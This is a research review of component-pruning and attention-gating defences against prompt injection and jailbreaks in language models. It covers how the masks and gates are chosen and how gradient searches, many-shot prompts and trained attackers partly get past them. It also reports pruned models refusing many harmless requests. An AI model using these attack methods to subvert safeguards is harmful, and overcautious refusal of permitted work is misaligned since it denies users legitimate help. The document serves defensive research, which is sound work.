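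Average success therefore tends to rise more slowly with repeated tries than the simple formula predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes evidence that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of tries, while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that jailbreaks don't follow a clean power law. A defender who reports success for each request separately doesn't have to rely on either finding.

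Clustered failures can reverse a comparison between defences. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries per request, however, SAGE had failed at least once on 12 of the 100 requests and the classifier on 10. The team also found that in an early version of one experiment, neither the prompt nor the random seed changed between tries, so the 100 tries amounted to one. Counting the distinct replies would reveal this problem.

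An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which breaks the independence assumption in the other direction. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model got uniformly low scores against Data Sentinel at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. The 3% limit doesn't cover attacks that improve like this. After 6,000 injection attempts failed in another test, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

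### How strong should the test attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. Developers can reasonably reply that most attackers have less computing power than this, and that increasing the amount an attack needs prevents some attacks. Willison thinks training against prompt injection has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against systems where an attack could do irreversible damage.

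Anthropic also argues that its tests deliberately favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are targeting, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. They also can't compute gradients through a model whose weights they don't have. A pruned model that fails only against gradient search might be safe enough behind a monitored interface, at least while its weights stay secret and no closely related model is public.

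However, most of Nasr and colleagues' attacks used no gradients, and the successful searches on AgentDojo typically took between 13 and 110 queries. The effort of searching also protects less against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because an attacker can reuse the result of one search. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it. And if the developer releases the pruned model's weights, anyone can use gradients to search for attacks on their own computer, where the developer can't count the attempts.

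## Does removing instruction-following components stop prompt injection?

Users rely on a model's ability to follow instructions, so a defence against prompt injection can remove that ability only for outside content. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attempts this without changing the model's weights. (This is a different team from the one that mapped the IOI circuit.) The method silences a small part of what the model stores about untrusted text and processes everything else as usual.

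Each layer of a language model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. An attention head at a later position uses the key to calculate how much weight to give that token, and the value is the information the head then takes from it. The model stores both vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

Attention is the only way information moves from one position to another, so a planted instruction can influence the reply only through the cached keys and values of the untrusted text. Few component-removal defences can rely on such a bottleneck. Erasing all these entries would stop every injection, but the model could no longer read the document. CachePrune works only if some entries make text act as an instruction and the model doesn't need those entries to understand the content.

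### How CachePrune chooses what to mask

Each "neuron" the paper removes is one entry in a layer's key or value vectors, not an MLP neuron. One example is the 40th number in layer 12's keys. Every token has its own number in that position.

To choose the entries, Wang and colleagues start with eight prompts that contain injected instructions. For each prompt they obtain a clean reply, which answers the user, and a poisoned reply, which obeys the injection. They then measure how strongly the model prefers the poisoned reply:

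*L* = average of [*p*(poisoned) − *p*(clean)]

where each *p* is the probability of the reply's first token. Every number *h* in the cache of the untrusted text gets a score

*a* = *h* × ∂*L*/∂*h*

which estimates how much *L* would fall if *h* were zero. Orgad and colleagues scored weights in much the same way. An entry may matter at only one or two tokens, so its final score is the highest that it reaches anywhere in the untrusted text.

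The next step spares entries that the model needs for clean answers. The team splits each score into a part that favours the poisoned reply and a part that favours the clean one, then expresses each part as a share of its total over all entries. An entry qualifies for masking only if its poisoned share is more than three times its clean share. For example, an entry with 0.4% of the poisoned total and 0.1% of the clean total qualifies. If it had 0.2% of the clean total, the method would spare it, because its poisoned share would be only twice its clean share.

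The method takes the highest-scoring entries that qualify until it has 0.5% of all entries in the cache. It sets them to zero for every token of untrusted text in every later prompt. This mask never changes, so the defence needs no extra calls to the model.

The team scores only the first token because one or two words at the start of a reply were often enough to switch the model between the user's task and the injected one. Scoring the whole reply worked worse, leaving attack success at 14.8% on one test, compared with 7.4% for the first token alone. But the team saw this switching only when the poisoned reply dealt with the injection first, not when the model answered the user and then obeyed the injection. An attacker could aim for the second order, and the paper gives no separate results for it.

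### Fixed attacks

The main tests used existing injections on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, CachePrune cut attack success from 27.9% to 7.4% on SQuAD, a set of questions about a paragraph, and from 69.0% to 15.2% on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining several facts. In a third test, where the model had to summarise a conversation without answering the questions in it, attack success fell from 14.5% to 2.0%. The other two models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, started with lower rates, and CachePrune brought them to 5.5% or less on every test.

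Masking hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. With no injection present, Llama's F1 score on SQuAD (out of 100) was 28.2 before masking and 28.7 after. Both scores are low because the test compares whole sentences with very short reference answers. With an injection present, masking raised the score from 19.6 to 22.8, which is still below the injection-free score, so the injections still spoiled some answers. A simpler defence that replaces every space in the untrusted text with a special character left attack success at 13.3% on SQuAD and 26.2% on HotpotQA. Encoding the untrusted text lowered the HotpotQA rate to 3.1%, but Llama could then barely read the text, and F1 fell to 4.2.

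Masking more entries reduced attack success further. On SQuAD with Llama, attack success was 4.4% with a 1% mask and 0.8% with a 5% mask, and the larger mask lowered F1 on clean prompts only to 27.5. Without the sparing step, a 5% mask cut F1 to 6.5 and left attack success at 7.9%, but the step made almost no difference with the default 0.5% mask.

The steady fall also means that the default mask leaves in place entries that can still carry an injection. An adaptive attacker would look for inputs that rely on those entries.

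Halving the chosen entries was nearly as effective as setting them to zero. It lowered attack success on SQuAD to 10.8%, about five sixths of the reduction achieved by zeroing them. In the earlier jailbreak result, by contrast, scaling the output of selected heads had only a weak and erratic effect.

Most of the masked entries were in the middle layers, and more were in keys than in values. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mask mainly changes how the reply attends to the untrusted text and leaves the content of that text mostly intact. That would explain why the mask doesn't disrupt ordinary answers. It would also mean the injected instruction is still in the cache, where a head that attends to it strongly enough could read it.

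### Injections unlike the eight examples

If the mask removed everything that lets untrusted text act as an instruction, it shouldn't matter which injections the defender used to learn the mask. Wang and colleagues tested this by learning one mask from injected programming tasks and another from injected requests in ordinary language.

| Injection in the test | No mask | Mask learned from code | Mask learned from text |
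|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 17.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Text | 45.2% | 16.9% | 9.2% |

Both masks helped with both kinds of injection, so they can't depend entirely on the subject of the request. But nearly twice as many text injections succeeded with the mask learned from code as with the one learned from text. Some of the entries that matter for text injections apparently matter less for code, so the eight coding examples didn't reveal them. Component D in the pancake example, which worked only in French, was a more extreme case of the same problem.

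The team also tried four wordings of the command that introduces the injected task. A mask learned from any one of them lowered attack success on all four, to between 7% and 15%. A mask learned from a varied set of wordings gave the best result on three of the four. A defender should therefore vary the examples, though an attacker can still try something the defender didn't think of.

### The adaptive attack on CachePrune

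An appendix to the paper tests an attacker who had access to the model's gradients, knew the score *L* that the defender used to choose the mask, and used the same example prompts, 24 in all over three trials. The attacker added ten tokens in front of each existing injection, using GCG to choose tokens that raised *L* so that the model would prefer the poisoned reply. The same ten tokens had to work for every prompt. The team ran the search against the undefended model, two defences that mark untrusted text, and CachePrune.

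On Llama 3 8B with no defence, the optimised tokens raised the attack success rate on SQuAD from 27.9% to 97.9%. With the two marking defences, the rate reached 99.9% and 100%. With CachePrune, it rose only from 7.4% to 7.7%.

This is a much better result than most defences achieve under adaptive attack. The same search also succeeded on the undefended model, which is one of the checks a fair test needs. But this was only one fairly small search, with ten tokens and 20 passes over the prompts. The attacker looked for a single sequence that worked on all the prompts, which is harder than optimising a separate one for each. The score also covered only the first token of the reply, so the search did not optimise for injections that take effect later in the answer.

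It's also hard to tell why the attack gained almost nothing. The mask may have removed what the optimised tokens depended on, or the search may have got stuck. The paper plots the search's score only on undefended models, where it clearly improved. A similar plot for the masked model would help explain the result by showing whether the score rose without changing the reply or never moved.

The results on the other two models are weak evidence that CachePrune resists a capable attacker, because the search helped the attack little even with no defence. It raised attack success from 9.0% to 12.1% on Mistral-7B and from 10.2% to 10.3% on Phi-3.5-mini. CachePrune's rates in these tests were 1.4% and 1.6%. Using 30 tokens or searching five times as long didn't help on Phi. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack had either reached its limit or needed a better search method to escape a poor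 solution.

### Why this differs from pruning the whole model

If a developer deleted the same entries for good, the model might stop following instructions from anyone, because the user's request would pass through the same damaged layers as the web page. By contrast, CachePrune applies its mask only to text that the application has already marked as untrusted, so the same words can work as an instruction in the user's message but not on a web page.

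In the toy model with pathways P and Q, blocking both could reduce utility by more than the defender was willing to accept. If the removal affects only the reading of outside documents, the defender doesn't have to preserve instruction-following there, and can also cut more pathways for the same loss of utility. The 5% mask on SQuAD is a good sign that this is possible, at least for short factual questions. The mask might do more damage to a task that depends on the exact wording of a document, such as translating a page of instructions.

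The mask works only if the application knows where the untrusted text begins and ends. That is easy when a program fetches a page and inserts it into a fixed template, but not when a user pastes the page into their own message. The mask also doesn't cover anything the model writes itself. If an agent copies a planted instruction into its notes and reads them later, the copy is cached normally, without the mask. The tests covered only single answers, so they couldn't measure how often this would matter.

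### Gates on attention

Shilov and colleagues also treat text according to its source, but they change attention weights instead of deleting anything. Their system, Heads of Security, labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each head then has a gate for every pair of labels, and the weight it gives to token *j* becomes proportional to

*g*ⱼ × exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ⱼ is the head's usual attention score for that token and *g*ⱼ is a gate between 0 and 1. Llama-3.3-70B needs 46,080 gates, compared with its roughly 70 billion weights. The team trains them on pairs of replies, one that follows the user and one that follows an injection. If every token in a prompt has the same label, the gates in Llama cancel out and the model behaves exactly as it did before training.

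Separate gates for each head worked better than a uniform reduction. The team also tried turning down attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head of GPT-OSS-20B. Cutting its relative weight to about a tenth reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With a set of learned gates, 1.1% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 59.6% of tasks. Cutting the weight to about 4% in every head almost eliminated successful attacks, but task completion fell to 22.6%.

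Gates that stop a model from following injected instructions may also stop it from warning the user about them. When the team asked the original GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, it reported 11.0% of them, whereas the gated model reported 3.1%. The model reported 28.2% when the team switched on only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text.

### How well the gates hold up

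The 10% success rate for trained attackers against gated GPT-OSS-20B applies when the model reasons at medium effort before acting. At low effort, the best attacker reached 36%. That attacker had succeeded in 40% of its training attempts against the gated model, while the one trained on the gated model at medium effort had succeeded in only 3.2%. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attacker had too few successes during training to learn from.

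The same problem affects the paper's most impressive result. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the trained attackers succeeded 99% of the time without the gates and 1% with them. But the attacker trained directly against the gated Llama never succeeded during training, and the 1% came from an attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

Attacks with gradients were far more successful. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents that use tools, an existing gradient search succeeded on 2% of cases with the gates and 31% without them. With the same computing budget, an improved search that an AI system had tuned against the gates succeeded on 90% of cases with them and 95% without. On AgentDojo, the first search succeeded on 48% of cases with the gates and 55% without. If Shilov and colleagues had tried only that search, and only on InjecAgent, the gates would have appeared to stop almost every attack.

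They also ran the improved search on Llama-3.3-70B, with 50 times the computing budget per case because the model is larger. It succeeded on 12 of 20 cases without a defence, 7 with the gates and 6 with SecAlign. The sample is too small to rank the two defences. The AI system had tuned the search on GPT-OSS-20B, so a version tuned on the gated Llama might succeed more often.

CachePrune has so far faced only a gradient search that nobody had tuned against the defence, the kind that did badly against the gates on InjecAgent. CachePrune's attacker did optimise against the defence's own score, but nobody spent dozens of attempts improving the search method after it failed.

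### Deleting the injected text

Another option is to remove the injection from the text and leave the model unchanged. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called Rennervate. As the model begins a reply, Rennervate records how strongly each attention head attends to each input token. A small classifier uses these patterns to label each token as injected or clean. Rennervate then deletes the injected tokens, and the model answers again from the remaining text.

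Self-repair can't undo the deletion of injected words, because the model has no missing part to compensate for and can't read the deleted words. The attacker has to get the injection past the classifier instead. Deletion also lets the model continue the user's task, whereas a detector that rejects the whole prompt stops it. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BASIS* that such rejections are often unnecessary, because the model would have ignored the injection anyway.

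Rennervate cut the success rate of fixed attacks from between 61% and 86% to 0.2% or less on five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The team then tested it against two adaptive attacks, in which a second language model rewrites an injection after seeing the system's reply. One attack could make up to 20 queries per case and the other up to 70. Both succeeded at least 94% of the time without the defence, but Rennervate reduced this to 2% or less on four of the models. On Llama 3 8B, the 20-query attack still succeeded 19% of the time and the 70-query attack 9%. The better result with fewer queries suggests that neither search was close to the highest success rate it could reach.

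A stronger attacker used gradients against Llama 2 7B and added a term to the objective that rewarded tokens the classifier would label clean. Across five datasets, the attacks succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, compared with 93% or more without the defence. However, plain GCG, which doesn't try to avoid the classifier, had succeeded between 0% and 7% of the time. Knowing about the defence therefore gave the attacker no clear advantage, whereas similar attacks have worked well against jailbreak defences whose detectors read a model's activations. Either this classifier is much harder to fool or the attacker made poor use of that knowledge.

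A result from the fixed attacks makes the second explanation more worrying. Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection of tasks and tested it on others. When the user's task was to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing and the injection asked the model to judge the tone of a film review, 23.9% of fixed attacks on Llama 3 8B still succeeded. That is a higher rate than any adaptive attack achieved, and an attacker could reach it just by choosing a different kind of task.

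Deletion can also damage the user's document. The team asked a judge to compare answers based on the cleaned text with answers based on the original. A 50% win rate would mean no loss. On the main dataset, answers based on the cleaned text won 44% to 47% of comparisons. They won only 2% to 17% when the user wanted grammar corrected and the injection included its own sentences for a second task. Fragments of the injected text often remained, and a single wrong deletion can spoil a grammar correction.

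### Attacks that optimise attention

Each of these defences uses attention to separate instructions from data, but attackers can optimise attention too. Suffixes found by GCG already tend to dominate attention, even though GCG doesn't optimise for it. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) targeted attention directly to attack StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in marked data. Their attacker had the model's weights, knew the whole prompt, and aimed to make the reply start with one fixed word.

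The table gives success rates on SecAlign models over 40 cases, so each case is worth 2.5 points.

| Model | Tokens the attacker could choose | Plain GCG | Attack that also optimises attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |

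SecAlign's developers had reported almost complete resistance to GCG. Information about the model's internals helped the attacker in every row, but so did a few extra tokens, which are easy to add for someone who controls a whole web page. Nasr and colleagues later broke the same family of defences without using gradients, so these models had more than one weakness.

Pandya and colleagues also compared GCG with a search that chose token swaps at random instead of using the gradient. The two did about equally well on average over 50 prompts. CachePrune and Rennervate both relied on GCG for their strongest tests. If its gradients are often this uninformative, GCG's failure against those defences is weaker evidence that they work than one would expect from a white-box attack.

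None of these attacks on attention were tested on a model with parts removed. They are still relevant because CachePrune mostly masks keys, and a key's remaining entries can still attract attention. The gates in Heads of Security also reduce attention but don't eliminate it. If a head's gate is 0.1 for untrusted text and 1 for trusted text, an injection can offset this by raising its attention score by about 2.3, since exp(2.3) is roughly 10. It would have to do this in enough heads to change the reply. The 90% success rate on InjecAgent suggests that some text can overcome the gates, though not necessarily by raising attention scores.

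| Defence and what it removes | Adaptive attacker tested | Success with the defence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CachePrune, from Wang and colleagues: 0.5% of key and value entries, in untrusted text only | Gradient search for ten tokens shared by all prompts | 7.7% on Llama 3 8B (97.9% undefended) | Searches tuned against the mask or run for each prompt; injections obeyed after the user's task; agents |
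| Heads of Security, from Shilov and colleagues: nothing, but gates change attention to untrusted text | Language model trained to write injections | Up to 36% on GPT-OSS-20B and 1% on Llama-3.3-70B | An attacker that gets enough early successes on Llama to learn from |
| The same gates | Gradient search tuned against them | 90% on InjecAgent with GPT-OSS-20B; 7 of 20 AgentDojo cases with Llama-3.3-70B | A search tuned on the gated Llama; deleting heads instead of gating them |
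| Rennervate, from Zhong and colleagues: words that a classifier labels as injected | Rewriting by a second model; gradient search that also tries to avoid the classifier | 0% to 19% for rewriting; 0% to 5% for gradients on Llama 2 7B | Gradient attacks on the other models; adaptive attacks that use unfamiliar tasks; agents |
| SecAlign, as attacked by Pandya and colleagues: nothing, only fine-tuning | Gradient search that also optimises attention, with 25 tokens | 57.5% on Llama 3 8B; 77.5% on Mistral-7B | The same attack on CachePrune, the gates or Rennervate |

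## Does removing harmful-response components stop jailbreaks?

CachePrune and the attention gates need the application to mark which text is untrusted. That doesn't work for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and the attack arrives in the same message as the request. A defender who prunes components therefore has to prune them for every prompt, so any resulting loss in the model's performance affects every user.

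The strongest evidence that removing harmful-response components can stop jailbreaks comes from Orgad and colleagues, who pruned individual weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP).

### Choosing the weights

For a request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, B-TAP starts from the loss

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Each weight *w* then gets the score

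*I* = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

averaged over many requests. Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by about −*I*. If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The method prunes weights with the most negative scores.

The sign of a weight's score matters because weights with positive scores suppress the harmful answer. In a separate experiment, pruning the weights with the most positive scores cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 6%. A method that ranked weights only by the size of their scores would mix these weights with the ones that promote the harmful answer.

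To get harmful answers, the team disabled refusal in a copy of each model and recorded its replies to 412 requests. They also scored every weight on 412 harmless tasks, this time ignoring the sign, since a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is worth protecting. The pruned set is the difference between two lists:

*S* = (top fraction *q* for harmful answers) − (top fraction *p* for harmless answers)

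For Llama, *q* was 0.004% of the weights and *p* was 0.07%. At most 0.001% of the weights were pruned, which suggests that most of the weights on the harmful list were also on the harmless one and stayed in the model. Keeping these weights protects ordinary abilities, but an attacker may be able to use them too.

### Results on eight jailbreaks

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on requests from a different collection, using eight kinds of jailbreak. The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning for five of the eight, on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1.

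| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GCG suffix for all requests | 0.281 → 0.002 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Translation, with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Requests in encoded text | Not tested | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| 256 examples of compliance before the request | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
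| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning helped in every case, often greatly. But several of these attacks were weak to begin with, and reducing a weak attack's success by 99% is little evidence of how well pruning would work against a strong one.

The other three attacks are writing the opening of a harmful answer for the model, removing the weights that support refusal, and fine-tuning on harmful examples. Apart from fine-tuning on harmful examples, the hardest test combined the first two attacks. In that test, the pruned Llama scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Much of the ability to write harmful answers was therefore still there in two of the three models. The test doesn't directly measure what a user could do, because a prompt can't remove refusal weights.

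The same combined attack looked far less successful on held-out requests from the collection the team had used to choose the weights. The best pruning settings lowered harmfulness on these requests by 92% to 97% while reducing accuracy on trivia questions by at most 10 points. The two tests may have used different settings, so the difference in requests may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect if pruning works best on requests like the ones the defender started with.

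Pruning carried over well from one subject to another. The team chose which weights to prune using a single type of harm, such as malware, removed any examples that overlapped with a second type, such as privacy violations, and tested the model on the second type. Harmfulness fell substantially for almost every pair. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped considerably, but their overlap with the weights for trivia questions was close to zero. This is good evidence that harmful responses on different subjects share the kind of bottleneck a defender needs. The test does not cover attackers who keep the subject but change the form of the prompt.

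Two controls make the result more convincing. When the team pruned random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model, neither harmfulness nor ordinary ability changed. Pruning the next-highest-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones did, and the difference was larger under stronger attacks. In Llama, pruning the lower-ranked weights also impaired instruction-following more. The choice of weights therefore matters, although the lower-ranked ones also contribute to harmful answers.

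### An attack that pruning didn't stop

The fourth row of the table hides the most interesting failure. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the start of the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attacker chooses how many to include. Orgad and colleagues tried ten different numbers on 400 requests and kept the best of three attempts at each. These are some of the scores for Llama:

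| Examples in the prompt | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 |
| 128 | 0.458 | 0.266 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 |

With up to four examples, pruning appears to have worked almost perfectly. With 16, the pruned model is about as harmful as the original; it is slightly more harmful, but the difference could be chance. A defender who tested only up to four examples would have wrongly concluded that pruning worked.

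The usual way of reporting the result also overstates how well the defence works. At 256 examples, pruning lowers harmfulness by 44%. But an attacker would use whichever number of examples works best on each model, which is 128 for the unpruned model and 32 for the pruned one. Between those two scores, the reduction is 38%.

This is the clearest case so far of plain text recovering a removed behaviour from a pruned language model, without any search against the pruned weights. The experiment doesn't show how the examples do this. They might activate components that the original 412 requests hardly used, or they might supply a pattern that the model can continue without the pruned weights. The examples didn't work on the Qwen models, whose scores stayed below 0.05 however many the prompt contained. Some models may lack the mechanism that the examples rely on, or the pruning may have disabled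 it.

### Was any attack optimised against the pruned model?

None of the eight is clearly a text attack optimised against the pruned model, though GCG comes closest. Orgad and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests, then tested it on the rest. They report running GCG against the pruned Llama, but don't say whether they repeated the search on it or reused the suffix they had found on the original. On the Qwen models, the suffixes barely worked even before pruning (the models complied, but with text about Marvel characters and fitness), so the team didn't test GCG on the pruned versions.

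The fine-tuning attacks did start from the pruned models, but they change the weights, which an ordinary user can't do.

Repeating the GCG search on the pruned model would improve the test, but a search that scored the whole answer would be better. In Llama, that search could also build on many-shot prompts, which already succeed part of the time.

Defences that act on a model's internals have looked strong before, then failed against attacks tailored to them. *Revisiting JBShield* describes one that defeats JBShield, which checks a model's activations for particular concepts. JBShield's failure doesn't show that pruning would fail too, because JBShield leaves the model's abilities in place, while pruning is meant to remove some of them. But it is a reason not to treat the near-zero GCG score as evidence that pruning is secure.

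Orgad and colleagues describe their pruning findings as "insight rather than a deployable defense". They say that practical use would require larger models, a fix for the side effects on nearby topics, and a way to combine pruning with existing safety training.

### Harmless requests that the pruned models refuse

Standard tests suggest pruning has small side effects. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest drop was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models had become more cautious.

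That caution is much more visible near topics that models learn to refuse. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the smaller one now apologised first 73% of the time and the larger one 46%.

The pruned models also became somewhat less useful as safety tools. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, without answering it, both Llama and the smaller Qwen model refused almost every time. Before pruning, Llama had refused half the time and Qwen hardly ever. When the team wrote the first few words of the explanation for them, both models continued with explanations that a judge rated only somewhat lower than before pruning. So the understanding survives, as Orgad and colleagues argue, but a moderator who asks the model for an explanation might not get one. Llama also became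 less accurate at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, labelling 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

### What further training brings back

Training the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples restored much of their harmful output, as measured by the usual classifier. But the classifier seems to have overstated the recovery, because many of the answers had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer without much content. When asked for a tool to automate fake business reviews, for example, the retrained original model gave a full specification, while the retrained pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description.

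The team therefore had a second model rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for the unpruned models. The pruned models had more answers rated between 1 and 4. The recovery was partial, but 30 examples is very little training, so an attacker with the weights might recover more.

Retraining on harmless data, the risk Lo and colleagues warned about, also restored some harmful output. After one pass through a general-purpose instruction dataset, the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.153 for harmfulness without a jailbreak, only about a third lower than the unpruned model's score after the same training.

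### Models without safety training

Pruning worked much better on models already trained to refuse. When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the best pruning setting cut harmfulness by 92% in the safety-trained Llama and by 48% in the version without safety training. Scores on trivia questions fell by no more than 5 points.

Orgad and colleagues tested pruning at successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released the intermediate versions. They removed each model's ability to refuse, to see whether pruning did anything beyond making refusal more likely. After the stage in which OLMo learns from example answers, pruning lowered harmfulness by 38.5%, but it also lowered trivia scores by up to 10 points. After the next stage, which trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones, pruning lowered harmfulness by 94%. Something in that later training seems to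 gather the weights behind harmful answers into a set that a defender can remove, though the team says that only a controlled experiment could separate this from the effect of more training in general.

Mistral-7B had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90% with refusal intact, but by 40% with refusal removed. Most of the apparent success on Mistral therefore came from additional refusals, which jailbreaks are designed to avoid.

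### Pruning a larger share of the weights

That result is relevant to a second pruning method, which Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested mainly on Mistral models in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. They removed about 3% of the weights, thousands of times the share that B-TAP removes. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work alone. An "unsafe ticket" would be a subnetwork that produces harmful answers.

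Their score takes little compute because it needs no gradients. It multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the activations that reach it while the model writes its answer. They computed this for unsafe and safe answers and divided the unsafe score by the safe one. They then pruned 10% of the weights in whichever weight matrix scored highest, recalculated, and repeated until they had removed 3% overall. Pruning in steps was essential, because removing 3% in one pass left 11.2% of answers to harmful requests unsafe and lowered the model's quality rating from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10.

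With the best version of the stepwise search, the share of unsafe answers from Mistral-7B fell from 22.8% to 1.2% when no jailbreak was used. Its quality rating also fell, to 7.13, and it refused 46.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 22.7%. Two larger Mistral models, with 12 and 23 billion parameters, ended up giving unsafe answers about 4% of the time and refusing around a quarter of these harmless requests.

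Pruning also reduced the success of four automated jailbreaks on Mistral-7B:

| Attack | What it does | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix with gradients | 53.2% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves whole prompts | 45.7% | 0.7% |
| PAIR | Has a language model refine a prompt | 54.0% | 21.8% |
| TAP | Has a language model explore a tree of prompts | 51.2% | 13.5% |

These reductions are useful, but a system that fails on a fifth of attacks isn't secure. The results were even worse for another architecture, a version of Llama 3 whose fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. Pruning lowered PAIR's success rate on that model from 68.2% to 43.0%.

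The attacks were also weaker than the ones a real attacker might use. Si and colleagues designed all four to target the original Mistral-7B and don't report searching again on the pruned version. Mistral-7B also wrote and judged the PAIR and TAP attacks, and it is a poor attacker compared with current models. A defence that tells the model to put safety first did better than pruning against GCG, PAIR and TAP, holding attack success rates to between 0% and 8.3%, though it refused harmless requests even more often than pruning did. Such instructions have failed badly under adaptive attacks, so pruning's less successful defence against the same attacks is weak evidence that it would withstand adaptive ones.

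The method may also work mainly by making Mistral refuse more. After pruning, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the largest changes were in how likely the model was to begin a harmful answer. Si and colleagues didn't report a test with refusal removed, but the B-TAP results on a later version of the same model suggest that the method would do much worse in one.

### Silencing attention heads

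Some researchers have tried a coarser approach, removing whole attention heads, usually to stop one particular jailbreak. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) addresses an attack that rewords a harmful request in the past tense, which makes some models treat it as a question about history.

The researchers looked for heads that were part of the circuit when the rewording succeeded but not when it failed, and set those heads' outputs to zero. They also tried a milder change, training a separate multiplier for each number in a head's output so that the model would refuse. In the full method, they fine-tuned the model to refuse with these multipliers in place, then removed the multipliers. The table shows attack success rates and, in the last column, refusals of difficult but harmless requests before and after the full method.

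| Model | Original | Heads ablated | Heads scaled | Full method | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% |

Ablating the chosen heads alone reduced the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Ablating random heads changed it by only 1 or 2 points, so the chosen heads play a part in the attack. But most of the attack's success remained without them. Other heads may carry the same signal, later components may compensate, or the circuit may be missing important parts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

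The full method is much more effective, but it changes the model's weights instead of removing any heads. Every model tested also refused most of the difficult harmless requests afterward. The method didn't affect general knowledge, whereas scaling alone cut Gemma's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 72.2 to 50.3.

After applying the full method to Llama, Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuit for the past-tense attack. It now contained one of the original eleven heads and two heads that had earlier appeared in both successful and failed attacks. Several of the original heads still distinguished past from present tense, some slightly better than before, so training had changed how the model used this information without removing it. The repaired Llama was also more resistant to two attacks it hadn't been trained on. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and LogiBreak's fell from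 30% to 15%.

In the head experiment in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, full ablation worked far better than scaling. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the experiment used a different kind of scaling. It multiplied a head's entire output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, with no training. Trained multipliers can weaken some parts of the output and strengthen others, which neither deletion nor uniform scaling can do.

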